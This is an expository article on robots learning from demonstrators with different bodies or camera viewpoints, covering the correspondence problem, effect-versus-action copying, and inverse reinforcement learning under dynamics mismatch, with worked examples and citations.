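# Imitating demonstrators with a different body or viewpoint

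## Learning a task from a demonstrator with another body or viewpoint

Imitation learning trains a machine from examples of a task done well, so that nobody has to program the task by hand. Usually the examples are recorded on the machine's own body. A person steers a robot arm through the task while the arm's cameras and joint sensors record what it needs to repeat the task. Often no such recording exists, and the robot may have to learn from a video of a person filmed from across a room, even though it has two steel fingers instead of a hand.

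In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) give the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person will probably scoop up all five and drop them in at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them over one by one. Both end with the pens in the cup, but the gripper cannot copy the scoop. The group also filmed a longer task, moving the pens into one cup and then into a second. They made 93 videos with nine different "hands", several of them household tools. A five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average, tweezers 27.8 and a set of quick-grip clamps 38.1. Even a human hand limited to two fingers took 14.9 seconds.

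The demonstrator (many papers write "expert" or "teacher") shows the task, and the learner must perform it with its own body. Each agent has its own domain, which is the combination of its body, its environment and the camera view.

### The problem in formal terms

The usual mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M = (S, A, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma, T)$$

$S$ is the set of states. For the gripper, a state specifies the positions of the pens, the cup and the gripper. $A$ is the set of actions, which are the commands its motors accept. The transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, including the chance that a pen slips. The reward function $r$ defines the task by scoring states or actions; for the gripper, it could be the share of pens in the cup. $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting layouts, $\gamma$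 is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less, and $T$ is the number of steps.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error: the gripper tries movements, collects reward, and shifts towards policies with a higher expected total,

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right].$$

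Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. From videos of the hand, an IRL method might infer a reward that is high when pens are in the cup. Learning from video also requires an embedding, a vector of numbers that a network computes from an image so that a program can compare images by the distance between their vectors. A useful embedding would place an image of the hand with three pens in the cup close to an image of the gripper with three pens in the cup, even though almost none of their pixels match.

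Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, state the cross-domain problem with two of these processes, $M_{\pi_E}$ for the expert and $M_{\pi_\theta}$ for the learner. In the first, the expert follows a policy $\pi_E$ that is optimal under a reward $R_{\pi_E}$, which the learner does not know. The expert's performances leave a set of traces $\rho$, each a sequence of states $(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ with no actions in it. The goal is a policy computed from those traces,

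$$\pi_\theta = f(\rho),$$

that acts optimally with respect to $R_{\pi_\theta}$, the reward in the learner's own process.

The definition does not relate $R_{\pi_E}$ to $R_{\pi_\theta}$. Stadie and colleagues relate them in prose by saying that teacher and student pursue the same goal, which is easy to accept for pens in a cup. In general, somebody has to choose a correspondence, a rule for which states, actions or outcomes of the learner count as equivalent to those of the demonstrator. The two MDPs alone do not determine this rule.

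Their experiments, all in a physics simulator, were narrower than the definition. Each task had an expert version and a learner version. For a point moving to a target, the camera angle (by about 40 degrees) and the target's colour differed. For a two-jointed arm reaching for a spot, the arm's length differed as well. For a balancing pendulum, only the pole's colour differed. Only the arm task, then, changed the body. Even so, a policy trained on first-person data and moved unchanged to the third-person version failed badly. Their method, which trains against a network trained to distinguish the two versions, learned reasonable policies on all three tasks.

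### What ordinary imitation has and this problem lacks

The simplest form of ordinary imitation is behaviour cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem. Given recorded pairs of state and action $(s,a)$ from the expert's trajectories $\tau^E$, it looks for the policy that makes the expert's actions most probable:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \tau^E}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

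Every symbol in that line becomes a problem when the bodies differ, starting with the action $a$. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying actions requires identical action spaces and transition probabilities. A video contains no action data. A sensor glove could record the person's finger joint angles, but the gripper has no such joints. Ordinary video also gives little direct information about force and contact (He and Xu, 2026, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*), so it does not show how hard to squeeze.

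Demonstrations vary in how directly they provide actions the robot can use. Steering the robot itself records actions in the robot's own format, while raw video records none. He and Xu place motion capture and hand-held recording devices somewhere between the two.

The state $s$ is also harder to compare. In first-person imitation, the learner can measure the difference between its own state and the demonstrator's. With two cameras and two bodies, there is no shared observation space, and subtracting one image from the other mostly picks up differences in the cameras and the colour of the hand.

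The remaining, less obvious loss is that nobody knows which moments match. Pairing frames by elapsed time fails because, ten seconds into an average performance, the five-fingered hand has almost finished with the pens, while the clamps are about a quarter of the way through. Stretching both videos to the same length does not fix this, because the hand's video has no moment when two pens are in the cup and three are still on the table. Paired data, in which the matching moments in the two domains are known, would solve the problem, but someone has to collect or label it.

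### Which differences matter for what

"A different body" covers several differences, which call for different remedies. He and Xu use a slightly fuller tuple, $E = (O, S, A, P, \Omega, R)$, that helps to sort them. Here $O$ is the set of possible observations, $R$ is the task specification, and $\Omega$ is the observation model, which turns the true state into what the camera shows.

| Gap | What differs | With the pens | What it affects |
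|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | $\Omega$ | One camera stands across the table, the other sits on the robot's wrist | Observations only |
| Appearance | $\Omega$ | Skin in one set of images, metal in the other | Observations only |
| Kinematics (shape, joints, reach) | $S$, $P$ | Five fingers can enclose all the pens, two cannot | What the learner can do |
| Action space | $A$ | Many finger joints against one open-or-close command | What the learner can do |
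| Dynamics | $P$ | The same squeeze holds a pen in one grip and drops it from another | What the learner can do |
| Execution speed | Timing of the traces; also $P$ if the body has a speed limit | 10.8 seconds against 38.1 | Depends on the task |

A separate $\Omega$ is useful because it distinguishes a moved camera from a new body. Burnwal and colleagues classify demonstrations without one, so both changes appear in their scheme as $S^E \neq S^I$, meaning that the expert's states differ from the imitator's. A learner that corrected for the camera's position could reproduce everything the demonstrator did, but the learner with the new body would still be unable to scoop five pens, even with perfect vision.

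A difference in viewpoint changes only the observations, but it can still hide information the learner needs. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* that most web video comes from an outside camera, which shows fine contact poorly, while a head-mounted camera moves with the wearer's head and often loses sight of the hand and object. If the decisive contact never appears in the image, matching the views cannot recover it.

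On the bodily side, Feng and colleagues describe what happens when a program converts the motion of a many-jointed hand into commands for a simple gripper, a step known as retargeting. Different human motions collapse into the same command, and some have no feasible version at all. Agreement on the format of commands does not close the gap either. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, give the case of two robots that both accept "move the hand by this much": the same displacement can still make contact with an object differently, because the grippers differ. They also draw the line between seeing and doing in much the same place as the table. New lighting in front of the same robot falls outside their subject. "Lift the cup" with a different number of fingers falls inside it, since the grasp itself may have to change. (Their "embodiment gap"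 is the work left over before a shared model runs on a particular robot. The more common sense, and the more useful one here, is the set of differences in shape, joints, actions, sensing and dynamics between demonstrator and learner.)

Dynamics can differ even between two robots of the same make. Burnwal and colleagues mention a fading battery, a heavier load and a more slippery floor as causes. The table's row on speed is awkward because the effect of a speed difference depends on the task. A slow learner has only a timing problem when gripping pens, since the pens stay where they are, but a slow arm is unsuitable for catching a ball.

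Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) provide the best controlled evidence that the split between seeing and doing shows up in practice, in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*. They fine-tuned one vision-language-action model (a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions) in simulated kitchens on 50 demonstrations from the target robot plus data from other robots, varying one kind of difference at a time. More variety in cameras and scenes raised success steadily, by 17% on average, but more variety in arms and grippers raised it only from 42% to 44%. Paired data, in which two robots carry out the same task in the same setting and, in the strictest version, along similar paths, helped with differences in arms and grippers. For those differences, it had an average advantage of 23% over unpaired data. The study tested only one model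 and only robot arms, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a human hand differs more from a gripper than one gripper does from another, and it would be surprising if variety alone worked better across that larger difference.

A robot that looks more like the demonstrator does not necessarily move more like the demonstrator. *ImMimic* (2025) divides the difference between human and robot into a visual gap and an action gap, which covers kinematics, dynamics, size and execution strategy. A comparison of human and robot movements over four tasks found that the action gap was generally smaller for grippers than for dexterous robot hands, although the hands look more human.

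### Recovering a reward or recovering a policy

A method can produce either a policy, which the learner runs directly, or a reward function, which the learner must still learn to maximize. Stadie and colleagues' definition requires a policy. Zakka and colleagues seek a reward function that any body can use, including bodies absent from the videos.

Cloning the demonstrator's behavior directly requires action labels in the learner's own format. When the demonstrations lack these labels, they can come from retargeted hand poses, for example, or from an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates which action leads from one state to the next. The learner then picks up any errors in the labels. Burnwal and colleagues explain that cloned policies are fragile even with accurate labels, because one wrong action can take the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action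 is a guess. However, cloning requires no trial and error on the robot during training.

Learning a reward from demonstrations doesn't require the demonstrator's actions, but the robot must then learn by trial and error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as alternating between adjusting the reward to better explain the demonstrations and adjusting the policy to collect more of that reward. Zakka and colleagues learn the reward once from video and then freeze it, but they still have to train the policy. In their simulated sweeping task, they trained a long stick, which can push all the debris at once, for 75,000 steps and a gripper for 500,000. At the simulator's eight actions a second, 500,000 steps is about 17 hours of continuous movement. That much practice is much easier to run in simulation than on a real robot,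 and their paper reports no policy learned on a real robot. With the pen videos, they checked only whether the learned reward distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

Some methods use a reward during training but don't recover one that can be used afterwards. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. If training succeeds completely, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state. A constant score doesn't define a task, so only the policy is worth keeping. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that GAIL does not attempt to recover rewards directly.

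Learning a reward is attractive when the learner has a different body. The gripper can't use "curl all five fingers", but "pens in the cup" applies to it unchanged. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea that a reward is the most compact and transferable description of a task to Ng and Russell's work of 2000, and shows that transfer needs conditions because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward learned from a single expert provably transfers to small changes in the transition law $P$. Transfer to any transition law is guaranteed if the reward is learned from at least two experts whose own transition laws differ enough. Both guarantees concern changes in $P$, but swapping a hand for a gripper also changes $S$ and $A$. Videos of the five-fingered hand fit "get the pens into the cup" and "lift all the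 pens together" equally well, and the gripper can only satisfy the first.

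## Deciding what to copy when the bodies differ

A two-fingered gripper learning from a video of a hand dropping five pens into a cup could copy the hand's movement, the path of the pens, or only the full cup at the end. The video does not determine which. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn treat this choice as part of the correspondence problem. The learner watches a demonstrator pass from a starting state through a series of subgoals. From a corresponding start, it must find and carry out its own actions that lead through corresponding subgoals, which may consist of states, actions or effects on the world.

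Even when two bodies are similar, there can be more than one way to match a movement. A person facing someone who raises her left arm can raise the left arm too, or raise the right arm to make a mirror image. When the bodies are less alike, someone has to make up a rule for what counts as a match. In Louis Herman's experiments on dolphins copying people, a raised tail counted as a match for raised legs, and wiggling pectoral fins counted as a match for waving forearms. The dolphins largely succeeded by those standards.

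In *Nine billion correspondence problems*, Nehaniv (2007) gives conditions for calling one behaviour a match for another. The matching behaviour must come from an organism or machine and resemble the original by design, which requires the imitator to have registered the original. The matching behaviour need not be new or learned. Nehaniv leaves open how to judge resemblance.

### The formal statement

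Let $X$ be the learner's states and $\Sigma^*$ all finite sequences of its elementary actions, and let $Y$ and $\Delta^*$ be the same for the demonstrator. A correspondence consists of a relation $\Phi \subseteq X \times Y$, which pairs up states, and a relation $\Psi \subseteq \Sigma^* \times \Delta^*$, which pairs up action sequences. The two have to fit together:

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \;\text{ and }\; (s,t)\in\Psi \;\Rightarrow\; (x s,\, y t)\in\Phi,$$

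where $xs$ is the state that the learner reaches from $x$ by carrying out $s$. In words, corresponding actions that start in corresponding states must end in corresponding states. For the pens, $\Phi$ could pair "all on the table" with "all on the table" and "all in the cup" with "all in the cup", while $\Psi$ pairs one scoop by the hand with five separate trips by the gripper. Pairing sequences instead of single actions makes this possible. The relation can also be partial: the gripper's state with two pens in the cup has no partner, and needs none.

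This condition is easy to satisfy in useless ways. A rule that counts every state of the learner as equivalent to every state of the demonstrator meets it whatever the learner does. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn therefore add an error measure $d$. They split the demonstration into action sequences $t_1, \ldots, t_k$, which lead through the states $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, and ask for learner actions $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, leading through $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, that make the total error as small as possible:

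$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big).$$

The two remaining choices are the measure $d$, which determines whether the learner has to match actions, states or both, and the granularity $k$, which determines how finely it has to match them. At $k=1$, only the end result matters. Some later methods learn the state relation from data, but Nehaniv and Dautenhahn leave it to an observer to judge any particular correspondence. The observer may be the demonstrator, the learner or a third party.

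### Two arms of different length

Suppose the demonstrator's arm has two links of 1.0 m each and the learner's has two links of 0.6 m. If the links have length $L$ and the elbow bends by an angle $q$ from straight, the hand is at a distance

$$r = 2L\cos(q/2)$$

from the shoulder. The demonstrator can reach 2.0 m and the learner 1.2 m.

The demonstrator reaches a cup 1.0 m away with an elbow bend of 120 degrees. A learner that copies the joint angles puts its hand at 0.6 m, 40 cm short of the cup. A learner that copies the hand's position reaches the cup by bending its elbow only about 67 degrees and turning its shoulder differently. It can do this for any target within its 1.2 m reach.

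Now the cup starts at 1.6 m, and the demonstrator drags it in to 0.8 m. The learner has a 0.5 m hook within reach and a wrist that can keep the hook pointing straight out.

| What the learner copies | Where its hand goes | What happens to the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | From 0.96 m to 0.48 m | It stays at 1.6 m |
| Hand position | It waits at 1.2 m, then follows the demonstrator's hand in to 0.8 m | It stays at 1.6 m |
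| Effect on the cup | From 1.1 m to 0.3 m, holding the hook | It moves to 0.8 m |

Neither way of scoring works well for the middle row. If only the final position of the hand counts, the learner's error is zero, although it never touched the cup. Scoring every instant would reveal the early gap between the learner's motion and the demonstrator's, but the learner could do nothing to close it.

The effect and the goal can also differ. The demonstrator may have pulled the cup closer in order to fill it. The learner can fill a cup anywhere within its 1.2 m reach, so it could stop pulling at 1.1 m. A measure based on the cup's final position would give an error of 0.3 m, but one based on whether the cup gets filled would give no error.

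Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, made this kind of comparison with simulated flat arms that leave a trail of paint. Their action measure compares changes in joint angle, their state measure averages the distance between corresponding joints, and their effect measure compares the strokes of paint. In one run they shortened all three of the learner's links from 20 units to 10 over ten attempts. The learner kept imitating robustly with the action measure, but did very poorly with the effect measure because short links cannot paint strokes as long as the demonstrator's. When only the middle link shrank, the action measure produced a smaller version of the pattern, while the state measure led the learner to choose other movements that roughly kept the pattern's shape. The simulation leaves out physics and collisions,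 and these results are shown as drawn trails without scores. Still, changing only the measure $d$ visibly changed how the same learner imitated the same demonstration.

### A distance between whole arms

The position of the hand does not determine the shape of the rest of the arm. In *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) describe a learner whose hand is exactly where the demonstrator's is, but whose arm is folded into a quite different shape. To address this, they compare the arms link by link, even when the number of links differs.

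The calculation first rescales each arm to a total length of 1. It then takes the position $p$ of the middle of each link and the direction in which the link points. For link $i$ of the demonstrator and link $j$ of the learner, with an angle $\beta_{ij}$ between them, the distance is

$$d_{ij} = \alpha_{tr}\,\lVert p_i - \hat p_j\rVert + \alpha_{rot}\,\frac{\pi}{2}\,(1-\cos\beta_{ij}),$$

where the two $\alpha$ weights set the importance of position and direction. Since a seven-link arm has no one-to-one match with a four-link arm, each pair of links also gets a weight for how closely the two correspond. The average of the weighted distances is the distance between the arms.

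The group tried recalculating the pair weights for every pose, so that links close together counted most. With a pair of two-link arms, this produced local minima, which are poses where a search that only makes small improvements gets stuck. Fixing the pair weights in advance and ignoring position ($\alpha_{tr}=0$) left a single minimum, where corresponding links are parallel. All later experiments used this version.

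For still poses, they trained a small neural network to convert the demonstrator's joint angles to the learner's. The training poses could be random and needed no labels, because the distance served as the training error. The network converted poses between flat arms with seven and four joints, in both directions. It also worked "reasonably well" on simulated Panda arms, a commercial seven-joint robot, when the group locked three or four of the learner's joints. Locking joints near the wrist had little effect on the overall pose, but locking one in the middle of the arm had more.

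For movement, they added the speeds of the links to the measure and used its negative as the reward in reinforcement learning. The learner controlled its own joint torques without a model of its dynamics, though the simulation had no gravity. When the arms were identical, the learner reproduced one five-second movement very closely after 7.5 hours of training. An agent trained on a single movement barely followed a new one, but an agent trained on 124 movements did much better. Learners with only three or four working joints moved their links in similar directions to the demonstrator's, but for some movements the distance stayed high because the locked joints prevented a closer match.

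These results show that a learner can minimize the measure, but they provide little evidence about whether doing so would get a task done, since the movements were random and involved no objects. For the two arms and the cup, the rescaling makes the poses identical whenever the joint angles agree, so the distance is zero even though the learner's hand is 40 cm short. That would be a good match for waving or posing.

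Several measures can be ranked instead of weighted. In *Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer*, Arduengo, Arduengo and colleagues (2019) had a wheeled robot, TIAGo, follow a person in a motion-capture suit. Their program takes the direction of each segment of the person's arm and multiplies it by the length of the robot's segment. It then works through an ordered list: stay within the joint limits, avoid self-collision, match the torso, match the hand, match the elbow. Each item can use only the freedom of movement left by the items above it, so when the robot cannot match both the hand and the elbow, it matches the hand. However, the hand's target comes from the rescaled arm, so a short-armed robot would still miss a cup that the person reached for.

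### How finely to match

Chess pieces illustrate granularity clearly because each type of piece effectively has a different body. In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) moved one piece around an empty board and had another imitate it. At end-point granularity, the imitator has to match only the total displacement. At trajectory granularity, it aims for each square where the demonstrator stopped, and at path granularity, it also aims for the squares the demonstrator slid across.

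If a queen moves three squares east, a king can follow in three steps. A bishop cannot reach the target square because it is the wrong colour, so it stops on an adjacent one. Requiring a finer match does not help if the imitator's body cannot produce it. Similarly, the gripper can match the end state the hand produces, but not how it moves each pen.

The formula for distance can also determine whether the imitator reaches its target. Suppose a rook has to reach a square three east and three north, and always picks the single move that brings it closest. If distance is the sum of the two gaps, it falls from 6 to 3 to 0 and the rook arrives. If distance is the larger of the two gaps, moving three east leaves it at 3, no other single move lowers it, and the rook stays where it is. The learning method in the paper's title, ALICE, partly makes up for choosing only one move at a time. It keeps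 a library of correspondences between the demonstrator's moves and the imitator's, and searches the imitator's own past moves for sequences that produce the displacement it needs.

### Several ways to copy an effect

A person slides a block away from the left edge of a table, from 10 cm to 20 cm. The learner's block starts 30 cm from the same edge. Copying the displacement moves it right to 40 cm, while copying the final position moves it left to 20 cm. Copying where the person's block ended up relative to the other blocks could move it to a third position.

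Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, define these as separate measures and add two for turning, one for matching the rotation and one for matching the final orientation. The measures agree if all the objects start where the demonstrator's did and the learner moves them in the same order. Otherwise, a learner cannot satisfy them all at once.

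Researchers recorded a person rearranging three blocks and reduced the 1,000 frames to six critical points, where a block changed direction or orientation by more than a set threshold. Simulated robots then repeated the task from a different layout, with a different displacement measure for each block. One platform was an arm that could pick up the blocks. The other was a set of three small wheeled robots that stood in for the blocks and had to ignore orientation because they could not turn freely while driving. Both platforms met their assigned measures, but the experimenters had chosen those measures by hand. They conclude that matching results is more complicated than the field generally acknowledges.

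### Mimicry, emulation and imitation

Psychologists were classifying kinds of copying long before the question came up in robotics. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* gives the basic distinction between emulation, where the learner tries to reach the same outcome, and imitation, where it tries to perform the same actions. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn translate a longer list of such terms into choices of measure and granularity.

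| Term | What has to match | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Actions alone | The learner makes the pulling movement, perhaps in empty air |
| Action-level imitation | Actions and states, in fine detail, including the apparent subgoals | It reaches, grasps and pulls as the demonstrator did |
| Emulation | States | It gets the cup to 0.8 m, with a hook if need be |
| Goal emulation | The goal that an observer attributes to the demonstrator, usually at the end only | It gets the cup to where it can fill it |

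Psychologists disagree about whether emulation requires any understanding of goals. *The direct perception hypothesis* recounts the early view that it does not, because the learner can reproduce the result it saw. But 18-month-old children who watch a failed attempt complete the action themselves, so they cannot be copying a result they saw. Infants of 14 months also emulate more often when the reasons for the movements are clear to them. A robot that measures success by matching the demonstrator's end state will likewise have the wrong target if the demonstration fails.

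It is hard to tell whether an observer has copied a movement or its result. In one well-known experiment, a chimpanzee got food out of a box either by lifting a block with a stick or by pushing the stick through a hole. Observers that used the method they had seen appeared to imitate the movement. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* objects that a stick in a hole is a visible result, so an observer could have made the same movement by copying that result. In *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012) removed physical results from the demonstrations, and all but one of the chimpanzees failed to copy even familiar actions. According to *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, chimpanzees that people have taught to copy on request do reproduce bodily movements,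 though less faithfully than children. The same problem arises with robots when only one motion can produce the result, because a robot that succeeds could have matched either the motion or the result.

### Is copying the effect always best?

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001) argue in *Like Me?* that an imitator succeeds if and only if it uses whatever its own body can do to produce corresponding effects. For dance, they count a sequence of effects. This view makes good sense when bodies differ. As Alissandrakis and colleagues point out, any robot that can open a cupboard, take out an object and put it on a table can imitate a person who does so, regardless of how it walks or which hand the person used.

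A robot painter that copies only the end result could cover a wall by throwing a bucket of paint at it. Alissandrakis and colleagues give this example of emulation and add that a sensible evaluation would also check for stains on the windows and the carpet. Someone who opens a chocolate bar without tearing the paper may also care about the paper.

A defender can reply that stains and torn paper are effects too, so the measure should include them. That saves the claim but makes it much less useful, because almost anything about a movement can count as an effect, including the position of a dancer's arm, so "copy the effects" no longer narrows the choice. *Like Me?* itself accepts that the judged success of an imitation depends on criteria that someone imposes or that the agent sets for itself. A single demonstration does not supply those criteria. The careful painter leaves a clean carpet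 and a ladder by the window, and nothing in the scene shows that the clean carpet is part of the job and the ladder's position is incidental.

Another reason to copy manner is that the learner may not know what each step is for. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes experiments in which a demonstrator performs both useful and useless actions on a box with a reward inside. When chimpanzees cannot see how the box works, they copy all the actions about as much as children do. When they can see that some actions are unnecessary, they tend to skip them, while children still copy them. The chimpanzees' policy would suit a robot that watches someone carry an opaque mug of tea. If the robot copies only the mug's final position, it may tip the mug on the way and spill the tea. Copying the steady, upright path prevents this, even if the robot doesn't know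 the mug contains tea.

Children keep copying useless steps, which looks wasteful if the reward is all that counts. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* suggests that copying the details of other people's behaviour may have helped bind early humans to their groups, as well as spreading practical skills. Much of the point of a greeting or a ritual is to do it the way others do, so a robot that found a shortcut would fail.

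For most household tasks, copying the effects is a sensible starting point, provided that someone adds the parts of the manner that matter. It helps to state these parts in terms of the object, because "keep the mug within ten degrees of upright" applies to any gripper, while "keep the wrist straight" applies only to a body with a wrist. A dance or a greeting involves no object, so the designer has to decide which parts of the two bodies correspond.

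## Telling what the demonstrator wants from what its body allows

Copying the effects of a demonstration helps only if the learner can tell which effects the demonstrator was aiming for. Some features of a demonstration occur only because the demonstrator's body allowed no alternative. A learner using inverse reinforcement learning can easily mistake these limits for aims, because the method explains every choice by a reward. If the learner wrongly assumes that an unused option was available, the demonstrator will seem to have disliked it.

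### A ramp beside a flight of stairs

A wheeled robot carries parcels to an upper floor by a ramp of 10 steps. Beside the ramp is a staircase that takes 4 steps. A learner with legs watches, and wants to know whether using the stairs carries an extra penalty $c$, perhaps because parcels get damaged there. Each step costs 1, so the ramp costs 10 and the stairs cost $4 + c$. A demonstrator that could use either would take the ramp only if

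$$10 \le 4 + c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c \ge 6.$$

A learner that thinks the stairs were available must therefore infer a penalty of at least 6. At exactly 6 the two routes tie, and at anything higher the learner takes the ramp. If the true penalty is zero, it walks six unnecessary steps on every trip. It can do worse in other buildings, because a penalty of 50 fits the demonstration as well as a penalty of 8, and would make the learner walk up a 53-step ramp to avoid four steps of stairs.

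More data of the same kind make the error larger. Many IRL methods allow for occasional mistakes by assuming that the probability of a route falls exponentially with its cost. The ratio of ramp trips to stair trips is then $e^{c-6}$. A demonstrator that takes the ramp on 99 of 100 trips implies a penalty of about 10.6, and one that takes it on 999 of 1,000 implies about 12.9. The wheeled robot takes the ramp every time, so the estimated penalty keeps growing as the learner sees more trips.

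A learner that knows wheels cannot climb stairs avoids this. The ramp was the only route the wheeled demonstrator could take, so its choice fits every value of $c$ and gives no information about the stairs penalty. A second demonstrator with legs can provide some. If it takes the stairs in the same building, then $4 + c \le 10$, so the penalty is at most 6.

Suppose the learner sees both demonstrators but still believes that the wheeled one could have climbed. It combines "at least 6" with "at most 6" and gets exactly 6, which looks precise even though the false belief makes the lower limit worthless. If the legged demonstrator had instead passed up an 8-step ramp, the upper limit would be 4, and no penalty would fit both demonstrators. That contradiction would help by showing that either the learner is wrong about what one of them can do or they do not share a reward.

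The assumption that the demonstrator and the robot share a reward is a strong one. A person with a sore knee may be able to climb stairs but prefer not to. Their reward then includes a penalty for climbing, which an accurate learner would recover even though it doesn't apply to a robot. Only the part of the reward that concerns the task, such as getting a parcel upstairs undamaged, should carry over. Watching one body doesn't let the learner separate that part from the penalty for using the body.

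### When the learner has the wrong model of the body

The ramp error is an example of a general result. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the three usual assumptions about how behaviour follows from reward. The first is that the demonstrator acts optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value. The third, maximum causal entropy, is that the demonstrator maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

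They call a model robust to an error if, despite the error, any reward that fits the behaviour has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The Boltzmann model is robust to many errors about how the demonstrator makes decisions, as long as the demonstrator gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong transition function, such as one in which wheels can climb. Nor are they robust to a wrong discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

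The discount result is easy to overlook because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a legged demonstrator discounts by 0.9 per step and incurs a stair penalty of 4 on the first step. The discounted total is then 6.5 for the ramp and 7.4 for the stairs, so the demonstrator takes the ramp. A learner that assumes no discounting infers that the penalty is at least 6.

Even with the right transition function, the inferred reward may not work for another body. Suppose the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. The wheeled robot can never get from the foot of the stairs to the landing, so the reward for that transition could be −100 or +100 without changing the value of anything the robot can do. But whether the legged learner should use the stairs depends on that reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that inferring a reward from behaviour in one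 environment cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under every other transition function.

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, every state reachable, and unlimited data. They cover any behavioural model in which the demonstrator ignores changes to the reward that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The negative result means the inference fails for at least some rewards, so a particular learner may still succeed. Knowing more about the reward can also help. For example, a wrong discount does no harm if only one transition carries any reward.

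The definition is also strict, since it requires exactly the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the transition function to have little effect, but leave the analysis to later work. They returned to the subject in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

### How much a mismatch can cost

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a limit on the damage. In its setting, the expert and learner share the same states, actions, starting positions, discount and reward. Only their transition functions, $T^E$ and $T^L$, differ, and the learner does not know $T^E$. The reward depends only on the state, because the best action for reaching a state may differ between bodies.

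The learner receives the expert's state occupancy, the discounted share of time that the expert spends in each state:

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s).$$

The standard maximum causal entropy method looks for the most random policy that produces the expert's state occupancy in the learner's own environment. The same calculation gives the reward, which is the set of weights on states that makes the learner's occupancy match the expert's. Sometimes no policy can produce a match, as when the expert spent time on the stairs and the learner has wheels. The paper gives a matrix test for whether a match exists, and other methods score how feasible each demonstration is.

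Let $V_1$ be the learner's true expected reward after learning from an expert with the learner's own dynamics, and $V_2$ the same quantity after learning from the mismatched expert. Then

$$|V_1 - V_2| \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d, \qquad d = \max_{s,a}\, \lVert T^L(\cdot\mid s,a) - T^E(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The distance $d$ adds up the differences in the probabilities of the next states, for whichever state and action differ most. It runs from 0 to 2.

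For $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is $90d$. No two policies can differ by more than 20 in total discounted reward, so the bound is uninformative once $d$ passes about 0.22. The distance between wheels and legs is 2, the maximum, because "climb" always takes them to different places, even if every other action has the same result. The bound is useful for small differences, such as a slightly more slippery floor. Someone building a simulator of the expert's environment can also use it to work out how accurate the simulator needs to be.

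A three-state example in the paper shows how a limit on what the expert can do can look like a preference. From the start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step, and another leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. The learner always reaches the state it chooses, but the expert lands in the bad state with probability $\epsilon$ when it chooses the good one.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the expert ends up in the bad state one time in ten. The standard learner has to match that occupancy, so it chooses the bad state one time in ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected total reward is 7.2 instead of 9. This loss of 1.8 is a tenth of the 18 that the paper's bound allows, although the paper calls the bound tight and the loss does grow in proportion to $d$.

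#### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues' robust algorithm adds an opponent that sometimes takes control of the learner during training. Its strength is $1-\alpha$, the probability that it picks the next action. Training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate which states the learner visits when its own policy acts with probability $\alpha$ and the opponent acts otherwise.
2. Lower the reward of states that this mixture visits more often than the expert did, and raise the reward of states that it visits less often.
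3. Recalculate both policies, so that the learner's policy does as well as possible under the new reward and the opponent's does as much harm as possible.

After training, the algorithm discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy. In the three-state example, an opponent of strength 0.1 accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner's own policy can then choose the good state every time, and the loss disappears.

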